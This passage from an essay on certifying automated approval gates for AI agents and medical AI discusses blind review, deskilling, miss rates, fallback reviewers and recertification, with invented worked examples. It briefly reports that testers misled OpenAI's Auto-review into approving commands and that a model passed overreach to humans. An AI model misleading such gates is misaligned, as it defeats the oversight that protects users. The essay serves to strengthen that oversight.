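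Few of these misses seem to have been dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months and rates the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". However, the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, and the October pilots had outside evaluators from the start, according to Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

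### Hiding the gate's answer

Doctronic's reviewers judged recommendations the AI had already made, so automation bias may have raised their agreement with it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is less reassuring if both reviewers saw the AI's answer, which could have led them to the same conclusion.

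In a blind review, the physician decides without seeing the AI's recommendation. In this invented example, two physicians each review the same 1,000 renewals that an AI has approved, 40 of them wrongly.

| | Sees the AI's answer | Reviews blind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals caught, of 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Sound renewals questioned, of 960 | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 97% | 95% |

The blind reviewer catches three times as many mistakes, but the agreement rate falls by only two points, so someone who tracked only agreement would hardly notice the difference.

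Hiding the AI's answer from the reviewer isn't always enough, because Doctronic's AI also collects the medical history. If the AI never asks about a symptom, the blind reviewer won't know about it either. For some cases, the reviewer should question the patient independently.

A company can run a blind comparison before it lets the gate approve or block commands. People keep approving commands as usual while the gate records what it would have decided, without showing anyone. Experts who know neither answer then judge every request on which the people and the gate disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest. The company can also plant dangerous requests of kinds that are too rare to wait for.

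Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under staged release. That is a fair description of the last stage. If an AI made five serious mistakes in a month, a random 10% sample would have only a 41% chance of including any of them. Reviewing everything isn't necessarily much safer if the reviewers have begun approving out of habit. A certifier can improve the sample by drawing more of it from the riskiest drugs or commands.

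Utah may soon define review in law. A draft published on 24 November 2026 would require a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft also lists five things that don't count as meaningful review. But a physician can evaluate each output separately and still go along with nearly all of them, so a certifier would need to measure what the review catches.

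### Why the comparison goes out of date

Both sides of the comparison change after release. A new model may catch some dangers that its predecessor missed, but miss others that its predecessor caught. Attackers also learn which requests get through. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

A better agent can also make the gate's miss rate look worse. Suppose a gate misses 5% of obvious dangers and 50% of subtle ones. If a new agent makes far fewer obvious mistakes but about as many subtle ones, the overall miss rate rises even though the gate hasn't changed.

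| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious dangers proposed | 80 | 10 |
| Subtle dangers proposed | 20 | 20 |
| Dangers the gate misses | 14 | 10.5 |
| Miss rate | 14% | 35% |

The miss rate has more than doubled, even though the gate hasn't changed and less harm gets through. People's miss rate would probably rise too, so comparing the gate's new miss rate with an old human baseline would make the gate look worse than it is.

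Users may also give a trusted agent riskier work. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and it promotes the gate as a way to leave agents running for hours. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, although the safety data it had published in August covered only Claude Code. The 13.6% that human testers caught in Claude Code is weak evidence of how well people check other agents, such as one that sends emails.

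### Losing practice

People may get worse at a check once they do it less. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

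The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that using AI made the doctors worse, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres' workload nearly doubled, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 when those with AI are included. Tired or hurried doctors could find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture.

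Another result in the same study supports this doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. Trials usually find that such AI raises detection, so something besides lost skill probably lowered the later figures. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to get used to a machine pointing things out.

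The timing of the doctors' decline matters more to a certifier than its cause. An AI system that found adenomas in 25% of similar patients would have performed worse than these doctors in late 2021 and better than them a few months later. A certifier who first measures human performance after release may therefore set the standard too low.

### Keeping the old baseline

The certifier should measure people's performance before release and keep the result, along with the requests, the prompts and each person's answers. Each new version of the gate can then judge the same requests, and the certifier can check whether that version still beats the people the gate replaced.

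A fresh measurement instead shows how well people would do if the organisation switched the gate off today. It is worth making if the work has changed so much that the old requests no longer resemble it, a redesigned prompt might help people catch more, or the organisation is considering a return to manual approval. The certifier should randomly assign consenting users to approve by hand for a while, rather than rely on those who still choose to.

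If people now do worse on comparable requests, the old standard should stay. Otherwise the gate could pass with a higher miss rate because it had made people worse at reviewing. If people do better, for example because of a clearer prompt, the standard should rise.

### The person who gets the hard cases

Most gates still need a person. Auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. The person gets little practice and may have to judge a request in the middle of a long session they haven't been following.

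They also have a reason to say yes, because in auto mode approving the blocked action restarts the automation. If most earlier blocks were mistaken, the person may assume this one is too. Doctronic's physicians considered 31% of escalations unnecessary, and a doctor who expects false alarms may read the next case less carefully.

Earlier results suggest that people may approve many of the harmful actions that a gate blocks or refers to them. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, and Yan's participants let through nearly half of the overreach that a model had passed to them. The testers didn't know that auto mode had blocked the commands, so a prompt that shows why a command was blocked might help.

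A poor fallback can let through many of the dangerous requests that the gate blocks. Suppose a gate blocks 90 of 100 dangerous requests, and 20 of the blocked requests go to a person, who approves half. Ten more dangerous actions then run, so the whole system misses 20%, twice the gate's own rate of 10%.

The certifier should therefore test the fallback separately. During ordinary work, evaluators can plant dangerous and harmless requests that the gate will block repeatedly, and record how many of each the person reviewing them allows. If nobody is awake when an overnight agent gets stuck, the safest default is to leave the action undone.

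### When to certify again

A certificate should list the changes that end it or limit it until someone repeats part of the test.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model in the gate | The full test set, compared with every approved version |
| New model in the agent | A fresh sample of the requests it makes |
| New tool or source of information | Requests that use it, plus a sample of the old ones |
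| New class of action | New test cases and a new human baseline |
| Stricter or looser settings | Both error rates |
| Serious miss | Similar requests, then everything in that severity class |
| Expiry date | Everything, including the fallback |

Small adjustments belong on the list. After the early results, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless escalations but could also increase misses, and the physicians' earlier reviews wouldn't cover the new settings.

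Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy at Stanford, calls a related risk "scope creep". According to TechTarget, she worries that vendors may make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than at the start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits this risk in the acne pilot by requiring all parties to sign any change to the approved proposal and by expiring after 12 months. A company that buys a gate should similarly require notice before the vendor changes the model.

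One serious miss doesn't always mean the gate has got worse. If the certificate allows five a month, a sixth could be bad luck. But if it allows one severe miss in ten years, a gate that just meets this limit has only about a 10% chance of a miss in its first year, so a miss that early is good reason to suspend the certificate for that class of action.

### What to record

For each request, the log should contain the versions of the gate and the agent, the rules in force, the input the gate received, its decision and reason, any override by a person, and any damage later traced to the action. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell whether a rise in blocked requests came from a new gate or a new agent.

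OpenAI monitors how often Auto-review approves and rejects requests, how much delay it adds, how often users override it and which commands it often flags. These figures help find needless friction, but none is a miss rate. If the gate starts to allow a rare kind of dangerous command, its approval rate will barely change.

Planted tests in live traffic can detect that change, provided the evaluator ensures that the dangerous commands never run. Suppose a gate normally misses 5% of dangerous requests, and the evaluator plants 100 different ones a month and raises an alarm at ten or more misses. If the true miss rate rose to 15%, the chance of an alarm that month would be about 94%. If the rate hadn't changed, there would still be an alarm in about 3% of months, or once in three years on average, so an alarm should be followed by a larger test. In the meantime, the organisation can return to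 an earlier stage of release, with a person approving the riskiest actions before they run.
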